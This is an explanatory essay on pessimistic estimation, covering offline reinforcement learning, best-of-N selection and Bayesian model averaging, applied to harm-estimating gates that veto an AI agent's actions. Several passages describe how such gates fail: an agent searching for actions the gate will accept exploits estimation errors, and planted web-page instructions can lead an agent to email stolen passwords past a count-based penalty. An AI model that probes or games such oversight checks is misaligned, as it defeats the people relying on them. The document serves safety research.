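Choosing the option with the highest average reward in a record of past choices can go badly when some options were tried only a few times. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best option always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the record. Every other option gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. If ten of these options appear in the record once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gave a reward of 1 on its only trial. The learner then prefers that option to the best one and gets half as much reward on average.

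More data on the best option wouldn't help, because its estimate was already exactly right. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any record size of 500 entries or more, there are problems where the best option makes up more than 90% of the record and the learner still loses nearly 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jin and colleagues call the cause a spurious correlation, which arises because the learner uses the same data to choose an option and to estimate its value. This is the optimizer's curse, and uneven evidence makes it worse, because the options with the fewest trials tend to have the largest estimation errors.

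### Ranking options by a lower bound

The usual remedy is to rank options by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true mean probably exceeds. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for rewards between 0 and 1. After *n* independent trials, there is at most a 5% chance that the observed mean is more than √(ln 20 / (2*n*)) above the true mean. The learner subtracts that amount from the observed mean as a penalty.

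Suppose one option has a mean of 0.60 after 1,000 trials and another has a mean of 1.0 after two. The penalties are 0.04 and 0.87, so the lower bounds are about 0.56 and 0.13, and the learner picks the option with 1,000 trials. With many options, the penalties must be larger for all the bounds to hold at once. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a version that also covers estimates that are too low. With 100 options, its penalties are about two thirds larger than those above.

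Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof that this works. Assume that every option's true value is within its penalty of the observed mean. The chosen option is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound, because the learner picked the highest. The best option's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true value. So

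loss ≤ 2 × (penalty on the best option).

With 100 options and 1,000 trials of the best one, the loss is at most 0.13 with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include the penalties on the other options, so this limit doesn't depend on how much the record contains about them.

Despite its guarantee, the lower bound can lead the learner to choose a worse option. If the options' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, options that succeed on both of two trials go on to succeed 75% of the time on average, and the learner should have picked the option with two trials. If the success rates cluster around one half, as tightly as if each option had started with five successes in ten trials, the average is 58%, and the learner was right to follow the lower bound. The lower bound is meant for someone who doesn't know how success rates are spread, since someone who does can do better on average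 by using that knowledge.

### The same bound as an estimate of harm

For a gate, the corresponding number is an upper bound on the probability of harm. If every failure in the example is a harm, the option with 1,000 trials did harm 40% of the time and has an upper bound of 44%. The option with two trials did no harm but has an upper bound of 87%, and an action that nobody has tried has an upper bound of 100%.

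When harm is rare, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound than the exact binomial limit, because it adds the same penalty whether the observed rate is 0% or 50%. This looseness matters more for a gate than for an offline learner, which only ranks its options. If every bound is ten percentage points too high, the learner's choice stays the same, but a gate with a 1% threshold blocks every action.

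### When a task takes several steps

In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the agent can do afterwards, so errors in later estimates affect earlier ones. To address this, Jin and colleagues use pessimistic value iteration, which starts at the last step and works backwards. For each action in each situation, the algorithm estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, then subtracts a penalty for scarce data. It raises negative results to zero and caps the rest at the maximum reward possible from the remaining steps. It then picks the action with the highest result and uses that result as the situation's value when it moves back to the previous step.

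The appendix of *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version for problems small enough to list in a table. Its penalty for an action in a given situation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the record contains that action in that situation. An untried action gets the same penalty as one tried once.

Suppose an agent has to install a software update and earns a reward of 1 if the installation works. It can begin on a test copy of the system or go straight to the live server, and each route takes two steps. In the recorded data, 800 of the 1,000 attempts that began on the test copy succeeded, as did all four that went straight to the live server. The live server therefore has the higher average reward.

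With the 95% Hoeffding penalty, the last step is worth 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 on the test copy and 1.00 − 0.61 = 0.39 on the live server. The algorithm then moves back to the first step and subtracts the same penalties again, which leaves the test copy worth 0.72. The live server's value falls below zero, so the algorithm sets it to 0, and the agent uses the test copy.

Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalties are large enough to cover every estimation error, the policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. This limit is about 0.15 here if the test copy is the better route. They also prove that for a broad class of problems, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no algorithm can improve on this limit in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

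The penalties add up over a long task. If an agent took 50 steps and had 1,000 records of each, this crude penalty would total 1.9, more than the maximum reward for the whole task. The algorithm would value every plan at zero and have no basis for choosing one. Smaller penalties based on the actual variation in the data would help, but a long task still needs far more evidence per step than a short one.

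### A record of good work is enough

Earlier theory usually assumed that the record covered every action in every situation, but the bounds above require much less. To measure coverage, Rashidinejad and colleagues take each action in each situation and divide how often the best policy takes it there by how often the record contains it there. The largest of these ratios is *C*\*. A record made entirely by an expert has *C*\* = 1. If there is one situation and the best option makes up a tenth of the record, *C*\* = 10.

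When a learner uses lower confidence bounds to choose between options in a single situation, its expected loss is at most on the order of √(*C*\*/*N*), ignoring logarithms, where *N* is the size of the record. The learner doesn't need to know *C*\* or which option is best, and it can do better than whoever produced the record. Jin and colleagues point out that frequent bad decisions in the record do no damage as long as the good ones also appear often enough.

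Assuming the worst is attractive for safety because an agent doesn't have to wipe a disk to learn to avoid it. The learner avoids wiping disks because the record contains no evidence that doing so earns a high reward. But the learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the record covers, so if the record contains only mediocre work, its performance may be mediocre too.

Lower confidence bounds aren't always the best way to use good records, either. Suppose the best option makes up two thirds of the record, so *C*\* = 1.5. A learner could ignore the rewards and copy the most frequent choice. With 100 entries, Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula limits its expected loss to about 0.003, and the limit shrinks exponentially as the record grows. They prove that no single setting of the penalty in their algorithm achieves both this exponential rate and the best rate for records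 with less expert work. This problem disappears when there are at least two situations to learn about. For an agent whose record comes from competent operators, copying what they usually did is therefore a serious alternative to estimating harm.

### Does the theory single out pessimism?

Xiao and colleagues dispute that worst-case theory favours pessimism at all. They consider a choice between options with different numbers of trials, and score each option by

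observed mean + *α*/√*n*.

A negative *α* makes the learner pessimistic, zero makes it follow the plain averages, and a positive *α* makes it prefer options with little data. All three provably have a worst-case loss within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, provided *α* isn't too far from zero.

In the worst case, the best option may be the one with the fewest trials. If it has been tried only four times, no rule can reliably identify it as the best, so every rule can suffer a large loss. Jin and colleagues get a different answer because they measure loss relative to the uncertainty about the best policy, and Rashidinejad and colleagues do because they consider only problems where the record covers the best option well. Both approaches give little or no weight to cases where optimism would do better.

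Whether pessimism or optimism works better can depend on which options the record covers. Suppose some options are good and others bad, and the record contains many trials of some and hardly any of the rest. If the well-tried options include a good one and no bad ones, a pessimist picks a good option and an optimist picks a bad one. The results reverse if the well-tried options are exactly the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result in every such environment. For any rule, there is an environment where it does arbitrarily worse than another reasonable rule.

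However, pessimism does better in more of the environments. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, are well tried. The pessimistic rule then has at least a 99.6% chance of having a smaller loss bound than the optimistic rule, which can match or beat it only if those five are the five worst. Simulations agreed with the bounds. As the number of options grew, the pessimistic rule beat the other two rules in nearly all cases, but with only two options, pessimism and optimism each did better in half of the cases.

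Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion under which pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. The criterion compares a rule's loss with how hard it is to predict the best option's value, so a rule must do well when the record is informative about that option. This shows when pessimism helps, but it is a reason to be pessimistic only for people who already care most about those cases.

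A gate usually has two options, to run the action or block it, and the record contains no special information about which is better. The reason for caution is that *L* is much larger than *B*. The theory leaves out this imbalance because it puts every option's average reward between 0 and 1, and the gate's threshold already accounts for the imbalance.

### Pessimism without counting

Large problems rarely repeat a situation exactly, so a learner can't count trials. Conservative Q-Learning, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, trains a neural network to be pessimistic instead. The network estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it. Training minimises

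*α* × (average Q-value of the actions the learner would choose − average Q-value of the actions in the record) + ½ × (prediction error)².

The first term lowers the values of actions the learner would choose and raises the values of actions in the record. If the two sets of actions are the same, the averages cancel and there is no penalty. If the learner would choose actions that the record lacks, training lowers their values until the learner stops choosing them or the added prediction error outweighs the reduction in the penalty. The size of *α* determines how pessimistic the network's estimates are.

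*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reversed the sign of the first term to get a network that overestimates the probability of failure. The network was then used to veto actions, which makes this the nearest experiment to a pessimistic gate. The learners were simulated robots that still practised as they learned, including a car in a maze with traps, an arm that had to push a block without toppling it, and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. The only safety information was whether a robot had failed.

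Before each move, the robot's policy proposed up to 100 actions, and the network estimated each one's probability of failure. The robot executed the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate was supposed to be below a threshold, but the robot executed the action even if it was not. With unbiased estimates, choosing the lowest of 100 would tend to favor actions whose risk was underestimated. The training counteracts this by raising the estimates for the actions that the current policy is inclined to propose.

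The threshold depended on recent failures:

threshold = (1 − *γ*) × (target failure rate − failure rate in the last round of training).

The discount factor *γ* was 0.99. With a target of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold was 0.02%. Once failures exceeded 3%, the threshold was negative, so no probability could be low enough and the robot had to fall back on the action with the lowest estimate.

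The method cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, and the robots did their tasks about as well or better. Stricter targets reduced failures further but slowed learning. Quite a few failures occurred even with a target of zero, mainly because the network was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the target after about 500 episodes.

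These results show that a veto based on pessimistic estimates can work, but not that it worked because of the pessimism. The most similar competing method also used a veto, but it measured uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 networks, so it differed in more than its degree of pessimism. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not test an unbiased network with a lower threshold, which is the comparison that matters for a gate. They tried three values of *α*, from 0.05 to 5, and got nearly the same performance from all of them, so the exact amount of pessimism seems to have mattered little within that range.

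Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if the network overestimates failure too much, no proposal passes and the robot stops. Their formal bound on failures keeps improving as the overestimate grows, so this problem can't be detected from the bound alone. They avoided it by capping the number of proposals at 100, but this broke the safety guarantee early in training. An ordinary gate that only blocks actions could not avoid the problem this way.

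### When low values undo what the agent learned

Excessive pessimism can also make an agent choose worse actions. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, trained robots offline with Conservative Q-Learning and then let them practise. When the task was to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, performance first collapsed and then took a long time to return to its earlier level.

The learned values were far below the true ones. Suppose a robot's policy is really worth 0.6, but the network estimates its value at 0.1. During practice, the robot tries a worse action and correctly records its value as 0.3. The worse action now looks better than the existing policy, so the robot switches to it. Performance recovered over the same period in which the values rose to a realistic scale. Nichols and Zeckhauser feared that chemicals could be misranked in the same way when assessors exaggerate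 one risk more than another.

Cal-QL stops training from pushing a value estimate down once it is below the value of a reference policy, normally the one that produced the record. The estimates are still meant to be too low, but no lower than the reference policy's known performance. Nakamoto and colleagues call such estimates "calibrated", though they don't mean that the estimates match frequencies.

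These are average results on 11 simulated tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100. Regret measures how much reward the robot lost during practice, from 0 (none) to 1.

| Method | Score after offline training | Score after practice | Regret during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| The same, with pessimism switched off for practice | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

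The first column shows that limiting the pessimism did not hurt performance before practice began. The middle row shows that performance was worse with no pessimism than with too much. On a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, Conservative Q-Learning fell from 55 to 13 during practice, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The limit helped most when the recorded data were narrow, such as a few human demonstrations. With varied data, the learned values were already realistic and the two methods did equally well.

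The counterpart for a gate would be a ceiling on the estimated harm of familiar kinds of work. If operators have restarted servers thousands of times and caused harm 0.8% of the time, the pessimistic estimate for a routine restart shouldn't rise much above 0.8% just because that particular server wasn't in the network's training data. Without such a ceiling, the gate may block the routine method and allow a worse one whose estimate is less inflated. The robots corrected their values by practising, but blocked actions produce no outcomes that could correct the gate's estimates.

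### Choosing among a language model's answers

The same problem arises in best-of-*N* sampling, where a language model generates *N* answers and a reward model, trained to predict quality, selects the one with the highest score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied why the results often get worse when *N* is large.

Suppose the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers exactly right, but gives the top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. Its average squared error is only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of having at least one worthless answer to choose from is 1% with 10 answers, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000, so the extra computation mostly turns up the reward model's mistakes.

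Huang and colleagues prove a limit on what any selection method can achieve. Write *ε*² for the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, and *C* for how strongly the desired answers concentrate on things the language model rarely produces. To match the best 1% of its answers, for example, *C* is 100. For any method, there are cases consistent with these numbers where the loss is at least

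¼ × √(*C* × *ε*²).

With *C* = 100 and a typical error *ε* of 0.05, the loss is at least 0.125. This bound resembles the coverage results for offline learning. A method can choose reliably only among answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, and *C* measures how far the desired answers are from them.

Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that penalises selecting any answer much more often than the language model would produce it unaided. If the penalty ensures that each answer is selected at most ten times as often, the worthless answers in the example are returned at most 1% of the time, however many answers the model generates. Huang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee in their framework, and that beyond a certain point its performance doesn't fall as *N* grows.

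They also tested the pessimistic method on several tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There, as *N* rose, the accuracy of best-of-*N* increased and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The pessimistic method stopped selecting for higher scores and kept its accuracy. But they show that best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N* can be optimal when the language model covers the good answers thoroughly. Limiting the search can therefore provide some of the protection that pessimism does. A gate's operator could limit how many versions of an action the agent may submit, without changing the harm estimates.

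### Which of these conditions hold for a gate?

A gate resembles an offline learner when it evaluates actions from a fixed record and the agent selects among many proposals. An agent that searches for actions the gate will accept, or that trains against the gate's estimates, will find the errors in those estimates, just as best-of-*N* does. A penalty for having little evidence then corrects a real bias. If a user asks for one specific action and the agent proposes only that, there has been no such selection, and a calibrated estimate needs no penalty.

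The offline learner also cannot find out more. With a gate, someone can often read the script or ask the user, so treating an action as dangerous because its effects are unknown makes most sense when such checks are impossible or too slow.

Pessimism does little harm to an offline learner's performance if the record covers a good policy, because the learner can fall back on it. In the software update, the agent lost almost nothing by using the test copy. But people often want an agent precisely for new jobs, where there may be no well-tried alternative. The gate then stops the job rather than redirecting it.

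The proofs also assume that the record comes from the same process the agent will face. Jin and colleagues allow whoever collected the data to choose actions in any way, even maliciously, but the consequences of each action in each situation must stay the same. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page changes what an ordinary action does. If the agent has sent 10,000 harmless emails, a penalty based on that count is tiny even when the next email contains stolen passwords.

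Whether those 10,000 emails are evidence about the next one depends on what the designer counts as the same action. If every distinct text is a separate action, almost nothing has been tried before and the gate blocks nearly everything. If all emails count as one action, the gate lets through the email containing the stolen passwords. The theory takes the list of situations and actions as given, so much of the gate's caution depends on how the designer defines that list.

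## What happens to an average over models when every model is wrong?

An estimator also needs a list of theories about how often actions do harm, and its designer seldom knows which is right. Bayesian model averaging uses them all and gives the most weight to those that have best predicted the data so far. The average is calibrated under the designer's assumptions if one of the theories is true. If they are all wrong, it can settle on a harm rate that is far too low or far too high, and more data then narrows the estimate around that wrong rate.

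### Weighting models by their predictions

A model here is any rule that gives a probability of harm. The designer assigns each model a prior probability of being true. Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by the probability the model gave to the recorded outcomes, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities, and the harm estimate is

P(harm | data) = Σ P(harm | model, data) × P(model | data),

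where the sum runs over all the models.

Suppose an agent has 2,000 scripts that look alike. Half of them do harm on 0.1% of runs and the other half on 10%. One script has run ten times without harm. About 990 of the 1,000 safer scripts would do the same, but only about 349 of the riskier ones. The posterior probability that this is a safer script is therefore 74%, and the average estimate is 2.7%. If all 1,339 scripts with this record ran once more, about 36 would do harm, which is also 2.7%.

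The estimate matches the frequency for every possible record if the prior gives the true shares of the two kinds of script. More generally, the method is optimal if we judge it over cases drawn from the prior (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*).

A model's weight in the average can also depend on choices that hardly affect its predictions. Many models contain an unknown quantity with its own prior. If the data place that quantity between −1 and 1, a prior with a scale of 100 gives nearly the same predictions as one with a scale of 10, but it cuts the model's posterior probability by a factor of roughly ten. A designer who widens the prior only to express uncertainty can therefore unintentionally remove most of the model's weight.

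### Settling on the nearest wrong model

Now suppose a script's true harm rate is 2%, while the only models on the list are still 0.1% and 10%. In 1,000 runs, the script typically does harm 20 times. Each harmless run multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.1% model by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, and each harmful run divides them by 100. Starting from even odds, the result is

1.11⁹⁸⁰ / 100²⁰ ≈ 26,000 to 1.

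The average estimate is then 0.1004%, about a twentieth of the true rate. After 2,000 typical runs, the odds are about 680 million to 1. A gate with a 1% threshold lets the script run every time and loses 1 per run on average.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where the posterior ends up in such cases. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which it concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the truth. For a true rate *q* and a model's rate *p*, this is

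*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

When the true rate *q* is 2%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is 0.0411 for the 0.1% model and 0.0513 for the 10% model. The difference of 0.0102 is how much the log of the likelihood ratio grows per run, on average, in favour of the 0.1% model. After 1,000 runs it adds up to about 10.2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 26,000.

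Relative entropy doesn't measure which error is more dangerous, and the model it ranks closest to the truth may not be closest by other measures. When the true rate is 2%, the posterior settles on the 0.1% model, which is wrong by a factor of 20, over the 10% model, which is wrong by a factor of only 5. If the true rate is above about 2.2%, the posterior settles on 10%. At 3%, this makes the average more than three times too high, although 0.1% is nearer in percentage points. The games studio with a 5% threshold would then block a script that is worth 0.40 per run. So when every model is wrong, the gate can be too cautious as well as too lenient.

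Near the crossover, which error the gate makes depends on luck. If the script with the 2% rate does harm 23 times in 1,000 runs, the odds are 52 to 1 in favour of the 10% model and the average is 9.8%. The chance of 23 or more harms is about 28%. Two operators with identical scripts could therefore get estimates of 0.1% and 9.8%, and both estimates would look well supported.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports this instability in published research. Economists had compared nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, and one version had a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, one version again exceeded 99%, but which one varied among five versions. Their analysis of simpler models suggests that such overconfidence is most likely when the models approximate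 the truth in very different ways, as the 0.1% and 10% models do.

In the script example, a direct check against the record would show that both models are wrong. The first predicts one harm in 1,000 runs and the second predicts 100, so a record of 20 is extremely improbable under either. Posterior odds don't reveal this because they only compare the models with each other. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that more data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally can't correct a wrong model. A rule that follows the most cautious plausible theory has the same problem if it uses these odds to decide which theories are plausible.

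The obvious fix is to allow every rate between 0.1% and 10%. The estimate after 1,000 runs is then about 2%. Yao and colleagues prefer to expand the set of models like this where practical. That is easy here because the true rate lies between the two models' rates, but a designer may not know which models are missing.

### One rate for every context

Suppose the estimator can learn any harm rate but assumes the rate is the same in every context. In reality, a tenth of contexts carry a 10% risk and the others carry none. The estimator learns a rate of 1%, which is the correct average.

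Like the constant 1% estimate in the earlier example, this estimate is calibrated but earns the user nothing. A gate that could identify the risky contexts would block 1,000 of 10,000 actions and earn 9,000.

More data narrows the estimate around a rate that is wrong in every context. After a million actions, the estimator assigns 95% probability to a rate between 0.98% and 1.02%, although no context has a rate in that range. The estimate also adjusts more slowly to change as data accumulates. If risky contexts then grow from a tenth to half of the agent's work, the true average rises to 5%, but after another 10,000 actions the estimate has only reached 1.04%.

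### Pessimism computed from the wrong model

A designer who distrusts the average might use the upper end of a credible interval, a range that contains the unknown value with, say, 95% posterior probability. When the model is right and the data are plentiful, such intervals usually contain the true value about 95% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this is generally not true when the model is wrong.

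In one example, a model estimates an average and assumes the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, the 95% interval contains the true average only 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the interval contains the true average 99.99% of the time and is twice as wide as necessary. Collecting more data fixes neither problem, because the interval and the estimation error shrink at the same rate.

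For an agent, the cause might be that actions come in sessions. Suppose each session has 100 actions in a single context, and a tenth of sessions carry the 10% risk. Harms then cluster, so the variance of the number per session is 9.9. The estimator with one rate for everything treats all actions as independent, which gives a variance of 0.99. Over many sessions, an upper limit that should fall below the true average 5% of the time does so about 30% of the time. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, but its margin is calculated under the same wrong assumption as the average.

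Jewson describes corrections that estimate the spread from the data instead of the model. Here, measuring how much the number of harms varies between sessions would give the upper limit roughly the right error rate. But the limit would still apply to the average over all contexts, and the gate couldn't be used to tell a risky session from a safe one.

### Learning more slowly

Another repair makes the posterior react less strongly to each observation. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) tested it on a problem where ordinary Bayesian averaging did badly even though the list of models included a good one.

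They generated data in which an outcome depended on four variables plus random noise, then averaged over models that used between 0 and 50 variables. Every model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. In fact, each data point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with all variables and the outcome exactly zero. The four-variable model still gave the best predictions, but the posterior gave more weight to models with many more variables. Up to a sample size of 100, the average had about three times the squared error of the best model, and it also underestimated its own error. The average recovered with more data, but recovery took even longer when models could use up to 100 variables. When the noise was constant, ordinary averaging did very well and the extra variables did no damage.

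An agent's log may also contain easy points, since commands such as listing a directory almost never do harm. But Grünwald and van Ommen predicted numerical outcomes, not rare harms. They call their test "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

Their fix raises the probability that each model gave to the data to a power *η*, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior. Ordinary Bayesian averaging has *η* = 1, and with *η* = 0 the data have no effect. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for *η*. For each value, it predicts every outcome in the record from the earlier ones and adds up the expected loss of a single model drawn at random from the posterior. It then picks the value with the lowest total. Scoring the averaged prediction instead would hide the problem, because a blend of poor models can score well.

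SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary averaging when the models were right and far better when they were wrong. When half the points were easy ones that carried little information, it needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy as without them, which is about as good as possible.

In the script example, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the odds after 1,000 runs from 26,000:1 to about 2.8:1. The average becomes 2.7%, and a gate with a 1% threshold correctly blocks the script. But the lower rate only delays the error, because after 10,000 typical runs the odds are 26,000:1 again and the gate allows the script. SafeBayes wouldn't prevent this either, since it is designed to find the model nearest the truth in relative entropy. The nearest model predicted well in the regression test, but here it is the 0.1% model.

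*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, changing the learning rate within a fixed range has almost no effect on predictions, so it can't restore calibration. A lower rate can still help a gate with a short record, but the operator can't count on the protection lasting.

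### Scoring the average itself

Bayesian averaging asks which single model best explains the data. Stacking, the method that Yao and colleagues recommend when no model is true, chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as good as possible. To avoid rewarding models for memorising the record, it predicts each outcome from all the others. The weights *w* are non-negative, add up to 1, and maximise

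(1/*n*) Σᵢ log Σₖ *w*ₖ P(outcome *i* | the other outcomes, model *k*).

With 20 harms in 1,000 runs, stacking gives a weight of 81% to the model that predicts a 0.1% harm rate and 19% to the model that predicts 10%, so the combined estimate is 2%. These weights are not probabilities that a model is true. They stay split between the two models as the record grows, because the mixture predicts better than either model alone.

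However, plain stacking is unsafe when the record is short. After 20 harmless runs, the best fit to the data puts all the weight on the 0.1% model, so a gate with a 1% threshold allows the script. With ordinary Bayesian averaging, the estimated chance of harm is still 1.2%, and the gate blocks it.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, combine the two ideas. Their method also scores the average's predictions, but it adds a penalty for moving the weights away from the prior. They minimise

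*λ* × (average loss of the combined prediction) + (relative entropy of the weights from the prior),

where *λ* grows roughly as the square root of the number of observations. If one of the models is true, the weights concentrate on it. Otherwise they converge to the mixture that predicts best.

These are the estimates for the script in the example, with equal prior weights on the two models and *λ* = √*n*. The true rate is 2%.

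| Method | 20 runs, no harm | 1,000 runs, 20 harms | 10,000 runs, 200 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Stacking | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 3.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

Of the four, only the predictively oriented posterior keeps the harm estimate above the 1% threshold throughout. The estimate starts high because the prior is even, and it falls as evidence comes in.

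One test by McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues resembles a gate's task because it involves predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They scattered 1,000 points over a square. The outcome was always 0 in one quarter, always 1 in the opposite quarter, and a coin toss in the other two. Each model was limited to one straight boundary between the outcomes. Ordinary Bayesian averaging settled on a single boundary and was overconfident in the coin-toss quarters, so a gate using it would rate some actions there as much safer than they are. The new method kept two groups of boundaries, which disagree exactly where the outcome is random, and their average came close to the true probabilities.

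This would help with the second case only if the estimates from the models on the list can vary with context. If each model uses a single rate for all actions, the best mixture still gives 1% for every action.

The method also did better on real data. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) tests it with a simplified physical model of how neutrons scatter off calcium nuclei. The ordinary Bayesian 68% interval covered only half of the measurements, and the new method gave a more realistic spread. The paper also introduces a much faster sampling algorithm, which cut one calculation on a dataset of crime in 85 French regions from about four hours to two minutes.

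The proof of calibration requires some weighted average of the models to match the truth exactly. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a warning from Yao and colleagues that averages can't reproduce every kind of truth. For a gate, the most important limitation is that an average never exceeds the highest estimate in it. Suppose one model covers only lost data and estimates an action's risk at 2%, while another covers only leaked secrets and estimates it at 3%. If the two hazards are independent, the total risk is about 4.9%, but no weighting of the models gives more than 3%. The designer has to combine the hazards inside each model before averaging.

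None of these experiments involved a harm that had never occurred. The first column of the table comes closest, with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 4.5% on the same evidence. When a harm has never occurred, the prior and the choice of method largely determine whether the gate allows the action.

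## Should the gate follow the average theory or the most cautious plausible one?

Averaging over an estimator's theories can understate the danger of an action even if the true theory is among them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which.

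Suppose nine of a committee's ten members put an action's probability of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 8%. The average is 0.89%, so a gate with a 1% threshold runs the action. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, each run loses 7 on average if the tenth member is right. Using the committee's highest estimate would prevent this, because the true probability can't exceed that estimate if any member is right.

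If each member is equally likely to be right, the average is still the better guide to a single run. Running the action then has a 90% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 10% chance of being worth −7, for an average gain of 0.11. An operator who follows the most alarming member gives up that gain in exchange for a limit on harm that holds whichever member is right.

### Two cautious rules

Theories aren't equally plausible, and a large enough set of them will include one that predicts disaster whatever the agent does. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose two rules that take each theory's posterior probability into account.

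The weighted-harm rule multiplies each theory's posterior by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. If one theory has a posterior of 90% and an estimate of 0.1%, and another has a posterior of 10% and an estimate of 8%, the products are 0.0009 and 0.008, so the gate uses the second theory's estimate of 8%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. By then, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm estimate only if its harm estimate is higher than the true one. The proof assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, and the operator can't tell from it how many observations are enough.

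Before that point, the rule can be less cautious than the average. Suppose the leading theory has a posterior of 50% and a risk estimate of 0.9%, while 50 other theories each have a posterior of 1% and a risk estimate of 40%. The leading theory has the largest product of posterior and risk, 0.0045 against 0.004 for each of the others. The gate therefore uses 0.9% and allows the action, even though the posterior-weighted average is about 20%.

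The plausible-set rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The gate then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories kept. In the same example, an *α* of 5% keeps only the leading theory, while an *α* of 0.5% keeps all 51 and raises the estimate to 40%.

This rule has a stronger guarantee, which doesn't require independent observations. Choose an acceptable probability of failure, *δ*. If

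*α* < *δ* × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. Misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior, but by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory is in the set, and the highest estimate in the set can't be lower than the true one.

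Both guarantees require the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior. The plausible-set rule also requires the designer to know roughly how large that prior is. If the prior is 1% and *δ* is 5%, *α* must be below 0.05%. When the leading theory has half the posterior, the plausible set can then contain about 1,000 theories, and the rule uses the highest harm estimate among them.

### Ten arms that may explode

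Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each on or off, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has on, and each pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The gate can veto any arm, and the episode also ends if it vetoes all ten or after 25 pulls.

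The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and updates those probabilities after every pull. Over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues compared the two cautious rules with the plain average and with a gate that used the true list.

With strict thresholds, the gate that followed the average theory caused no deaths, and the gate that used the true risk caused almost none. With looser thresholds, the average-theory gate caused frequent deaths and generally earned less than the true-risk gate. At a threshold of 10%, even the true-risk gate gave little protection, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

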